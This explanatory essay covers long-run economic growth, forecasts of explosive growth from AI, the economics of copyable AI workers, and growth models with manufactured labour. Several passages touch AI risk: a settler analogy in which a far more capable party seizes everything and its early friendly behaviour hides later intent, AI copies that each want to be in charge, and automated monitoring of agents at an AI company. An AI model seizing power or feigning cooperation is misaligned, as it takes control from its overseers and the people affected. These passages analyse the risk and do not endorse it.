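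Other research supports parts of the mechanism. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) uses differences in land between countries to test the claim that, before industrialization, better technology eventually made populations larger but not much richer. The growth model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) reproduces thousands of years of flat living standards followed by a steep rise in less than two centuries.

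### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

In 2020, David Roodman extended Kremer's approach from population to economic output in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His series starts in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, for a total annual output of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. A smooth accelerating curve with a B of about 0.56 fits the series very well and reaches infinity in 2047.

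To account for accidents of history, Roodman added randomness to his model and simulated thousands of alternative pasts. In some, growth took off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. Nearly every simulated path still reached infinity, though he had hoped that randomness would make this avoidable.

Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around the trend. After fitting the model to data up to 1700, he found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth too. By this test, the nineteenth century broke with the past in a way that smooth acceleration does not explain well. Since 1990, output has been unusually low compared with the simulations. AI Impacts' *Historical economic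 growth trends* likewise finds that the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the model's projection of it as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important when growth is fast, such as the time people need to adopt an invention. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosive growth turned into a collapse. He concludes that an economy whose growth feeds on itself is unstable in both directions.

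### Why the loop broke

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated a curve that had fitted the previous two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the date partly as a joke. According to Open Philanthropy, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Kremer's explanation is that people cannot have children as fast as they can adopt ideas. In the simple version of his model, population adjusts at once and income never rises. In reality, population takes time to adjust, so when technology improved quickly enough, income per person rose above subsistence. Above a certain income, parents began to have fewer children. Better technology still increased output, but people used the extra output to live better, and the number of inventors no longer grew as fast as output.

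This left a weaker feedback loop. If each invention makes the next one harder to find, steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. The long-run growth rate of technology is then proportional to the growth rate of population, no matter how rich the economy gets.

The owners of an AI workforce could turn output into more researchers, much as farmers once turned extra grain into more children, and would have no reason to build fewer as they got richer. The p in Kremer's equation would then include AI systems, so it could rise with output again. This would require AI that can make inventions itself, and in formal growth models, the result depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

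Roodman illustrates the full loop with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Reinvestment in the next generation is therefore four times as large, adding four units to each input. Each input triples, from two units to six, and output grows ninefold, to 36. The acceleration would be weaker if labour did not grow in response to output, as is now mostly the case for human labour.

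### How much of the early data is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological estimates of population, based on the number of dated remains, that economists had not used. The best of these were, if anything, slightly at odds with continuous acceleration. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend of acceleration going back to the first farmers.

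De Long had given a similar warning about his own series in a paper on Equitable Growth's site. His population figures agree with those of other authorities, but that does not make them correct, because historians often borrow from each other. Some estimates also already include an assumption about how populations grow, so a researcher who fits a growth model to them may only recover that assumption.

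Small errors in population estimates can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. In Kremer's figures, population grew from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500, doubling about every 1,100 years. Over the previous ten thousand years, it had doubled about every 1,850 years. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the later doubling time becomes about 2,000 years, and growth no longer appears to have accelerated.

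Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel, but argued that if the data from AD 1 to 1500 are worthless, both sides lose evidence, because the slow growth in those centuries was also one of the main arguments against continuous acceleration. He thinks we should then prefer the simpler hypothesis, a single accelerating curve. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He also argues that people consider three growth modes only because of a traditional belief in two sharp revolutions, and that this belief is hardly more reliable than the population figures.

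Christiano is right that extra parameters make a good fit less impressive. But simplicity is a weak reason to prefer a single growth curve when foragers, farmers and factory workers lived so differently, and Roodman's simulations show that the simple curve does not fit nineteenth-century growth. The data can't settle whether industry was a new growth mode or part of one long curve. The answer may not matter in practice, because both readings leave room for faster growth. As *A note on historical economic growth* observes, if industry was a new growth mode, another might follow it.

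### Clancy and Besiroglu on whether AI would restart the acceleration

In their 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. At 20% a year, an economy would grow as much in ten years as it does in about 90 years at the usual 2%. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy at 10 to 20%, assuming AI could do most or all human tasks.

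Besiroglu relied on the population–ideas loop. He thought growth stayed near 2% in the twentieth century because human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year. Electricity, chemistry and computers made workers more productive but did not replace them, so the limit remained. He argued that acceleration on this scale is "something of a historical norm" over thousands of years. He added that China, South Korea and other Asian economies have already grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries.

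Clancy accepted that growth had accelerated before but noted that a sudden influx of intelligence had never been the cause. He gave more weight to the past century, when people automated an enormous amount of work but American growth hardly changed, and he described a model that explains why. Suppose invention requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half, the other half take as long as before until the displaced workers retrain and help with them. Once they do, progress is twice as fast, however fast the machines are. If each year machines take over 1% of the tasks and inventions become 1% harder to make, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Growth explodes only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

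Besiroglu replied that partial automation could still matter a lot if there were enough digital workers. He estimated that with three quarters of all tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human labour. He also expected automation to accelerate. Engineers used to automate one small operation at a time, while making an AI model larger can improve it at many tasks at once. The computing power used to train such models had been doubling every six months. Clancy pointed out that a decade of such increases had not made the economy grow any faster.

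The twentieth century is good evidence about automation that always leaves people something essential to do, but it offers little evidence about what happens when nothing essential is left. Clancy's own model produces explosive growth in that case. The two men disagree about how long the last tasks would take to automate. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to delay AI in one sector after another, and he distrusted any economic model applied so far outside the conditions it was built for. Besiroglu concluded that a reasonable estimate could lie anywhere between 25% and 75%.

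### Farming or the human brain

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about which reference class to use for AI that improves itself. The posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly wanted to know whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

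Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to build better tools until it can take over most industries. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement nearly always run out, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s to make itself better at building tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Farming and industry also spread widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked easily between groups.

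Yudkowsky thought that farming set "too low a standard". He compared self-improving AI with the human brain, which let one species get far ahead of all the others. He thought the most important factors were how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements to itself, and whether early success makes later success easier. In his view, these explain why human brains took over while Engelbart failed.

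Hanson also counts the arrival of humans as a comparable event. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he says he groups it with farming and industry because all three suddenly and lastingly raised the growth of the world's capacity. He does not claim that any law requires them to share a cause. He also disagrees about what made humans special. In a conversation that AI Impacts recorded, he said that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. Evidence of an important difference from other primates could change his mind, so part of the dispute is a question for neuroscience.

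The world's growth rate doesn't determine how evenly the gains are spread. Humans pulled ahead of every other species even though, on Hanson's figures, their population doubled only once every 224,000 years. Industry grew tens of thousands of times as fast, yet countries all over the world adopted it. Whether one AI would pull ahead probably depends more on how easily others could copy it. Neighbours could copy farming by watching a farmer and taking some seed, but chimpanzees couldn't copy a human brain. AI could resemble either case, since rivals can learn from published methods but a developer can keep a finished model secret.

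### What two or three transitions can establish

Past transitions show that growth of 2 or 3% a year is not a law of nature. They are much less useful for predicting when the next transition will come, because the answer depends on how one measures time. Farming was the dominant mode for thousands of years and industry has been for only a few centuries, so a new mode looks far off when time is measured in years. Measured in doublings of output, however, industry has already lasted longer than hunting or farming did. On that basis, Hanson's preferred fit put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano also counts in doublings and finds that, by this measure, about half of economic history falls in periods of rapid acceleration.

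The size of the next jump is just as uncertain. Crawford extrapolates from the same three eras to double-digit growth, with the economy doubling every few years, while Hanson's estimate of the doubling time is in weeks. Crawford also expects the change to take decades, since a transition has to begin with the tools and habits of the previous age. Farming spread only about a kilometre a year, and horses still did most of the ploughing two centuries after the first steam engines.

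In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who trust neither the accelerating models nor the steady ones. On this view, growth has risen greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so they should give some probability to it happening again. That is a fair use of three cases, but it doesn't yield a specific probability. The cases also lack the feature that matters most for AI, because in every past transition people had to bear and raise the new workers. Even when human population growth peaked in 1968, the population would have taken at least 33 years to double at that rate.

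## What changes when a worker can be copied

Human workers became the bottleneck of the industrial economy because they did not multiply as fast as technology did, according to the talk *The economics of transformative AI*. A firm could add another AI worker by copying a file and running it on another computer.

People already copy software and machines. Once a programmer has written a spreadsheet, a million offices can use it at almost no extra cost, and any competent foundry can build an engine from another firm's drawings. But someone still has to choose the figures for the spreadsheet, and a mill owner had to decide what the engine would drive. Because these copies don't include the judgement needed to use them, more copies create more work for people. A copy of a worker would include that judgement, with effects well beyond cheaper labour.

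### What comes with the copy

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel imagines companies in which every worker and manager is an AI. He assumes these AIs can do basically anything a person can, and he is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right. His main claim is that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the consequences of its being digital.

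A firm pays for training only once, however many copies it runs. If training costs F and running one copy costs c a year, then N copies cost F/N + c each in their first year. Training that costs $1 billion comes to $100,000 per worker with 10,000 copies, and $1,000 with a million. The more copies a firm expects to run, the more it can afford to spend on teaching the original. Patel expects firms to give their AI workers doctoral knowledge of every relevant field, decades of business case studies, and familiarity with all the company's own systems. No employer would pay for that much education for one person, who could use it in only one place at a time and would eventually retire.

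Each further copy then costs only the hardware and electricity it runs on. Nobody knows how much that would be for a system as capable as a person. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, guesses well under $0.10 an hour, based on how much calculation a human brain does. Besiroglu's $30,000 chip, run continuously for three years, costs about $1.14 an hour before electricity. Both figures are far below most wages in rich countries, but a given budget could run more than ten times as many workers at the lower figure as at the higher one.

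A copy would also have the original's skills from the start, including tacit knowledge, which experts have but can't write down. Patel asks what Google could do with a million software engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its best known. Today, a young engineer acquires that kind of judgement by working near an expert for years, and much of it disappears when the expert retires.

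Copying also reproduces the original's flaws. Human engineers can catch each other's mistakes because they tend to make different ones, but a thousand copies of the same system may share a blind spot and all repeat the same error. And a copy knows only what the original had learned, so a copy of an engineer who understands Google's code would still have to learn another company's.

Patel thinks copies could pool what they learn after they are made. He imagines a central AI that sends out specialised versions of itself and then absorbs their experience, much as Tesla improves one driving system with records from millions of drivers. This is more speculative than copying. Developers can already duplicate a trained model exactly, but Genewein and colleagues found that current systems are weak at learning on the job.

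A firm could also copy a whole team. Patel's examples include the early staff of SpaceX and the "Traitorous Eight", the engineers who left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 to start a semiconductor company. Such groups succeeded partly because of how their members worked together, which a company doesn't get by hiring away one or two of them. If it could copy the whole group, it could assign the same team to a thousand projects at once.

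Finally, firms could quickly adjust their number of workers to demand. Erdil estimates that a new employee takes about six months to become productive, while a firm with access to idle chips could start a thousand AI workers within hours and stop them when the work ran out. But the world has a fixed number of chips at any moment, so once they are all busy, one firm can add AI workers only by taking chips from another. The same chips could still run accountants one month and structural engineers the next, whereas a human accountant would need years to retrain. The economy would therefore be short of computing power rather than particular skills.

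Patel concludes from this that the expensive jobs would be those in which more thinking keeps improving decisions. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for an AI chief executive that simulated years of market developments before each major choice.

### What copying leaves scarce

Data is a limit on growth, along with chips and electricity. In Patel's example, General Motors could create engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its software. He expects such data, and intellectual property in general, to become more valuable once skilled labour is easy to reproduce.

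Experiments are harder to multiply than the people who design them. A thousand copies of a chemist can plan a thousand experiments, but carrying them out takes a thousand sets of equipment, and adding chemists does not make a one-year trial finish in a month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the AI company Anthropic says that even an AI that improves itself could not discover what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it.

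Skill may depend on practical experience. People become good at running a hospital or a mine partly by dealing with problems that nobody had described beforehand. If AI has to learn such jobs the same way, it will first have to do them, at the pace of a real hospital or mine. Copying would then spread the lessons instantly, but it would not speed up the first round of learning.

Copied workers most obviously lack access to the physical world. A firm can't copy hands the way it copies software, and a robot takes motors, metal and a factory to build.

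### Firms that could reproduce

The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, asks why no exceptional corporation of 50 years ago has cloned itself and driven all the others out of business. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, differences in success, and offspring that resemble their parents. Companies vary a great deal, and markets select among them, but companies can't reproduce because nobody can copy the people who work there. A restaurant chain can copy its menu and kitchen layout, but each new branch still has to find its own staff. Many firms can't even preserve their culture as employees come and go.

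If one division of an automated firm did unusually well, the owner could copy its entire staff and have the copies enter a different market. Patel expects such firms to improve faster than human ones because each new attempt would start from a copy of what had already worked.

But selection also needs variation, and exact copies have none. If every company ran the same few models, an error in those models would affect every company, and there would be few differences for competition to act on. Specialised versions would restore some variety, as would differences in data, location and customers, which an owner can't copy. The argument is stronger for a firm's internal skill than for the whole firm, since copying the staff doesn't copy its contracts, licences or buildings.

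Patel also expects firms to become much larger. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because organising work inside a firm is often cheaper than buying each piece of it on the market. A firm can therefore grow larger as internal coordination becomes cheaper. Google's human chief executive can't personally supervise about 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code. Patel doubts that one firm would absorb the entire economy, because its internal plans could drift from what customers want, and profits and losses are the outside check on those plans.

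Patel is less convincing when he claims that employees in a firm of copied workers would no longer pursue interests of their own. That depends on what the original wants. Copies of a manager devoted to the company would cooperate, but if the original wanted to be in charge, each copy might want that too. Patel does expect conflict between AI managers who know everything about the business and shareholders who know almost nothing.

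The fictional history *Looking back from 2041* imagines a slower path. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, with human boards and little success. Firms automate management over the following years, but many keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive late in the decade. This order is plausible because copying a manager requires only chips, while copying a warehouse worker also requires a body.

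### Labour and capital

*Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the words "labour" and "capital" combine a superficial difference, whether something is flesh and blood, with unstated assumptions. Someone who learns that AI is capital may then think of it as being like an injection-moulding machine, which nobody expects to start a business. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can found and run companies, do research, and learn new skills. He acknowledges that nothing like this exists yet.

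The assumptions come apart when one lists them separately.

| | Engine | Human worker | AI worker of the kind Byrnes describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a factory make more? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can someone else own it? | Yes | No | Yes, under present law |
| Can it move to a different job? | Rarely | Yes, with retraining | Yes |
| Can it find new work for itself? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it spend its own wages? | No | Yes | Only if its owner or the law allows it |

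The AI worker resembles an engine in the first two rows and a person in the next two, so a model based entirely on either one will predict some of its effects incorrectly.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* keeps the conventional definitions, in which labour means human effort and capital includes factories, data centres and software. AI is therefore capital that can replace labour. These definitions are more useful for working out who receives the income, because an AI worker's earnings go to its owner. Byrnes's objection is about what AI can do. An economist could accept both by calling AI capital when discussing incomes and labour when discussing production.

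### Byrnes's trilemma

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* presents the double nature of AI workers as a trilemma: three principles that can't all be true, though economists have good historical evidence for each.

Economists' rule for workers is that labour keeps its value as the population grows, and their rule for products is that a manufactured good gets cheaper as production expands. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, for example, socks would be expensive only until factories expanded, which would take weeks or months. A third rule is that the world economy doesn't grow by anywhere near 100% a year.

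Byrnes then asks what will happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots that make up an AI worker. If the price is high, manufacturers profit by making more, and if it is low, entrepreneurs, including AI ones, profit by finding new uses for the workers. Supply and demand therefore keep increasing each other. Demand for socks stops growing when everyone has enough, but the first principle implies that demand for workers has no such limit. Byrnes concludes that production would expand explosively, until solar cells and factories covered the Earth's surface, and that the third principle must be rejected.

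One of several objections from readers of the post concerned units. The price of a chip could fall as a share of the whole economy while staying high relative to what the chip can earn, so both predictions could come true. They conflict only if one capable worker always produces about the same share of total output, which would not hold in a fast-growing economy.

Another reader described the problem as ordinary supply and demand. Both curves shift right, so the quantity of AI labour rises, but its price could rise or fall depending on which curve shifts further. Byrnes agreed that the price at any moment depends on how fast each curve shifts relative to the other, but he denied that the system would settle, because each shift causes the next.

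The same reader argued that there would be many markets for AI labour rather than one, and that averages could mislead. Average hourly pay in the United States rose during the Covid pandemic mainly because a larger share of the remaining work was highly paid. AI could likewise lower pay in most occupations while making a few human jobs more valuable. Byrnes replied that a superintelligent AI chief executive would not pay extra for a seven-year-old when it could hire another copy of itself. He thought the only plausible exceptions were jobs where customers want a human.

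*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay about a different AI scenario, gives the economists' objection in general terms. When supply rises, the price falls, which slows further increases in supply. The essay also allows for exceptions in which feedback reinforces a change, such as economic growth, the case Byrnes describes. A falling chip price would discourage chip makers, but it would also make each AI worker cheaper to employ.

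The trilemma shows that someone who accepts the first two principles for AI can't assume that its market will settle down as the market for socks does. It doesn't establish a growth rate, because neither principle covers how long it takes to build a chip factory. If the stock of chips, power stations and robots took ten years to double, both principles could still hold, and growth would be about 7% a year. The first principle is also less certain than Byrnes's reasoning requires, because the evidence for it comes from populations that grew slowly and whose members were also consumers.

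Economists who accept his premise tend to reach conclusions like his. In *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He writes that if you put this into standard economic models, "things go crazy almost immediately". He says his economist friends will find the idea obviously wrong and his AI friends obviously right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a system will exist, a question that economic training doesn't help to answer.

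Human wages depend on the same race between supply and demand. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do the same job, which is what that computing could have earned in its best other use. If chips were plentiful, this might be a few cents an hour. If they were scarce and computing could produce valuable research, a person whose work freed some computing for that research might still earn a good wage.

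### Does it have to be an agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, with no general agent at the centre. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and others test the designs. Together they could outperform people at everything, including developing new AI services, without any single system pursuing long-term goals.

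Almost everything about copying applies to AI services as well as to agents. A developer would train an AI circuit designer once, and every copy would have the same skill. A firm could run ten thousand copies on Monday and none on Tuesday. A large increase in output doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own, so doubting that it will have any is not a reason to dismiss fast growth.

Agents would matter because someone has to direct the work. The Next Web reports that one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future has companies of 100 people doing the work of 100,000. Each person would then direct the work of 1,000, with about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day for each worker's share. People could manage this only by giving broad instructions and leaving the rest to software that plans, assigns tasks and checks results. A collection of services run this way would behave much like an agent, whatever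 the individual services were like. Owners who wanted the full gain from copying would therefore have a reason to delegate more.

Drexler's picture still helps separate planning from having aims of one's own. A firm may delegate an enormous amount of planning to a system that has no aims beyond the plan. Whether the two would stay separate in practice depends on how reliably developers can control their systems' aims.

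### Immigrants, settlers and species

A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* observes that the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Economies take decades to absorb a new technology, but only years to absorb a skilled, educated and enterprising immigrant. AI workers resemble immigrants in that both arrive with skills that someone else paid for and can fill existing jobs or start firms. The comparison works badly for incomes, because immigrants earn their own wages, spend them locally and have legal rights, while an AI worker's wages go to its owner. The number of AI workers also depends on how many chips their owners can buy, rather than on how many people wish to move.

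Settlers are a darker version of the same comparison. In many parts of the world, they arrived with better weapons and tools, brought crops and livestock that multiplied in the new land, and took that land from the people living on it. Byrnes thinks that economics training directs attention away from such cases. It teaches that both sides gain from trade compared with isolation, which is true, but a sufficiently powerful party can gain more by taking everything than by trading. He adds that early friendly behaviour may reveal little about how a party will act once the balance of power has changed.

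This comparison holds only if the newcomers are far more capable, their aims conflict with those of the existing population, and both sides need the same resources. As with the gorillas, the uncertain condition for a general superintelligent agent is whether its aims would conflict with ours. Nobody in the Americas had designed the Europeans who landed there, whereas developers choose how to train an AI, can test it before release, and can retrain it if they dislike the result. They also own the data centres it runs on, at least at first. Byrnes is very pessimistic about whether this will be enough, because developers don't know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend.

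The comparison with a new species brings in evolution, which shaped animals to survive and reproduce, so every species tends to expand. Developers have so far selected AI systems for being useful to customers, which gives the systems no comparable drive to multiply. Patel's automated firms would reduce this difference. If firms could copy themselves faithfully and competed for chips, those that put the most into making further copies would become more common, whatever their founders had wanted. The species analogy would then fit a population of firms, even if no individual AI resembled an animal.

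The members of an AI population could also be more alike than settlers or animals of one species. European settlers belonged to rival nations, and animals of one species compete with each other for food. Copies of one AI might share aims and trust one another, which would make them better at cooperating than any human group. If several companies each ran their own copies, those copies might instead compete as fiercely as the companies do.

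People could also lose their central position without losing a conflict. If AI workers multiplied while the human population stayed at about eight billion, human activity could become a small part of the economy without anyone planning it.

### Thirty thousand agents

By 2026, AI companies were already running large numbers of copied workers. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, an agent running all day made about 1,100 decisions on average, or one every 80 seconds.

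This is good evidence that a firm can run tens of thousands of copies at once, but not that 30,000 agents do the work of 30,000 people. An agent may spend an hour on a small part of one task, and several may attempt the same problem and produce only one useful result. The number of agents also doesn't measure how much more the company produced than it would have without them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives more detail on how independently the agents work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of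 the work is at AL3 (AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, but none has reached AL5.

The index measures how people and AI divide the work, so it can rise even if the company gets no more done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work risks error. Moderate rating errors wouldn't erase the steep rise since February, but a change in how staff described their work could account for part of it.

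Whether people can direct so many workers depends partly on supervision, which already relies on machines to decide what a person should look at. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers.

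At Anthropic, more code has not produced an equal increase in finished work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's code output rose eightfold, but that Anthropic itself says this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become the bottleneck, as one would expect when a firm can copy the workers who write code but not the people who approve it. Comparing output before and after can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, and lines of code are a poor measure of value.

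In one experiment, nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of the gap that defined a research problem, while two human researchers closed 23%, according to The Next Web. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $2,000 per agent. A direct comparison like this is much better evidence than a count of agents or lines of code, but it covers a single problem and only two people. Progress on the problem could also be scored, and copies have their greatest advantage in such work because they can try many approaches and keep whichever scores best. More attempts help less when judging a result takes months or depends on taste.

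Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from a success rate of about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. In this test, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The progress shows that AI can take over some of the routine work of research. The test doesn't measure whether AI would choose good questions, because the system starts with a question already chosen and data already collected.

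Estimates differ on how much all this speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace would take an increase in productivity roughly ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as every researcher working about forty times as fast, and disagrees. It guesses that about five times would be enough, and takes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eight. These figures are for faster researchers. Adding copies usually helps less, because ten people can't always finish in a month what takes one person ten months. The effect of 30,000 agents therefore depends on how much of AI research they can do in parallel and how much has to wait for earlier results.

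## Growth models in which workers can be manufactured

A count of agents doesn't show what manufactured workers would do to a whole economy, because they would also need buildings, tools and power. Economists usually work this out with a production function, a formula that gives total output for any combination of inputs. The most common version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is yearly output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers.

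Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles output. Erdil's exponents of 0.3 and 0.6 add up to 0.9, so doubling both inputs raised output by only 87%. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or 1.59, and doubling capital alone multiplies it by 1.26.

A country with a fixed workforce therefore needs eight times as much capital to double its output. It also has to replace eight times as much worn-out machinery, but has only twice the output to do it with. Eventually replacement takes everything the country saves, and growth stops unless technology improves. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year, according to Trammell and Korinek's review of the research, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

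### When machines supply the labour

Suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Owners can then divide their capital between machine workers and the equipment those workers use. With the exponents above, they get the most output by putting two thirds into workers and one third into equipment. If they double their capital, they double both, and output doubles too. Output is now proportional to capital:

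Y = a × K

Here a is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s × a − d

Suppose each dollar of capital produces $0.50 a year, people invest 40% of output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows 10% a year. None of these rates falls as the economy gets larger, so growth continues without any new ideas.

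Trammell and Korinek interpret *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If research also raises that number, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second. People's share of total income falls towards zero. The machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people, but the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has to be above 1, and most estimates for today's economy are no higher than 1. Trammell and Korinek find no sign yet of faster growth, or of computers coming to make up most of the capital stock.

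Robots that are good at building robots but poor at serving customers could still produce fast growth. In one of the review's examples, machines can reproduce without people, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people. With the usual exponents, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines, so if the stock grew 30% a year, consumption would grow 10% a year. Patel's desert factories could therefore grow much faster than their customers' economy.

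Machine workers can be too expensive to be worth buying at first and still be adopted later. Trammell and Korinek credit this point to Hanson's 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. As equipment accumulates, human labour becomes scarcer relative to it and wages rise, so an expensive machine worker eventually becomes worth buying. In the model based on his idea, this happens once the equipment per human worker is worth more than half the price of a machine worker. A $1 million machine would start to sell when each human worker had $500,000 of equipment.

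### What a chip would earn

The growth rate of such an economy would depend largely on the cost of a machine worker. In Besiroglu's estimate for Patel, a $30,000 chip brings in a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in about four to seven months. If its owner immediately spent the income on more chips, the number of chips would double every two and a half to five months. Besiroglu's own figure was a doubling time of around a year, which allows for some costs he didn't count.

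The least certain assumption is how much computation a worker needs. Besiroglu put the brain's computation at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 chip does, but said the figure was "a bit unclear". Trammell and Korinek take the same number from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. Nobody can measure the brain's computation directly, because neurons don't perform countable operations as a chip does. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, a worker would need about ten chips instead of one.

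| Brain's operations per second | Cost of enough chips | Payback at $100,000 a year | Payback at $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $3,000 | 11 days | 22 days |
| 10^15 | $30,000 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10^16 | $300,000 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 10^17 | $3 million | 30 years | 60 years |

In the last row, the chips would wear out or become obsolete long before they had paid for themselves.

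A chip as fast as the brain would also need software that uses it as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that the brain might also have more memory than a chip and that it computes in a different pattern. His estimate leaves out the costs of the server, the building, the electricity and training the AI. It includes no robot, so it applies only to work done at a computer. It also assumes that chip makers could meet any level of demand without raising the price. On the other hand, he counts only one salary, although a chip running 168 hours a week could work as many hours as about four full-time employees.

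Wages would fall below $50,000 to $100,000 if owners bought chips in huge numbers, and the production function gives a rough estimate of how far. Suppose workers initially earn $75,000, produce $112,500 each and use capital worth three years of output. If owners buy $30,000 machine workers until another dollar spent on them earns no more than a dollar spent on equipment, each worker, human or machine, ends up with only $15,000 of equipment and earns about $27,000 a year. A chip then earns back its price in a little over a year, close to Besiroglu's rough figure. If people invest 40% of output and 10% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows about 25% a year with no improvement in technology.

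That result is sensitive to the full price of a machine worker, including any servers, power supply and robot body it needs.

| Price of a machine worker | Yearly wage | Growth without new technology |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $18,000 | 64% |
| $30,000 | $27,000 | 25% |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | 6% |
| $300,000 | $57,000 | None in the long run |

Owners would buy machine workers even at $300,000 each, because the machines would earn more than ordinary equipment does. Output would rise and then level off, since the machines couldn't produce enough to replace themselves and keep multiplying. So machines good enough to take people's jobs won't necessarily cause explosive growth.

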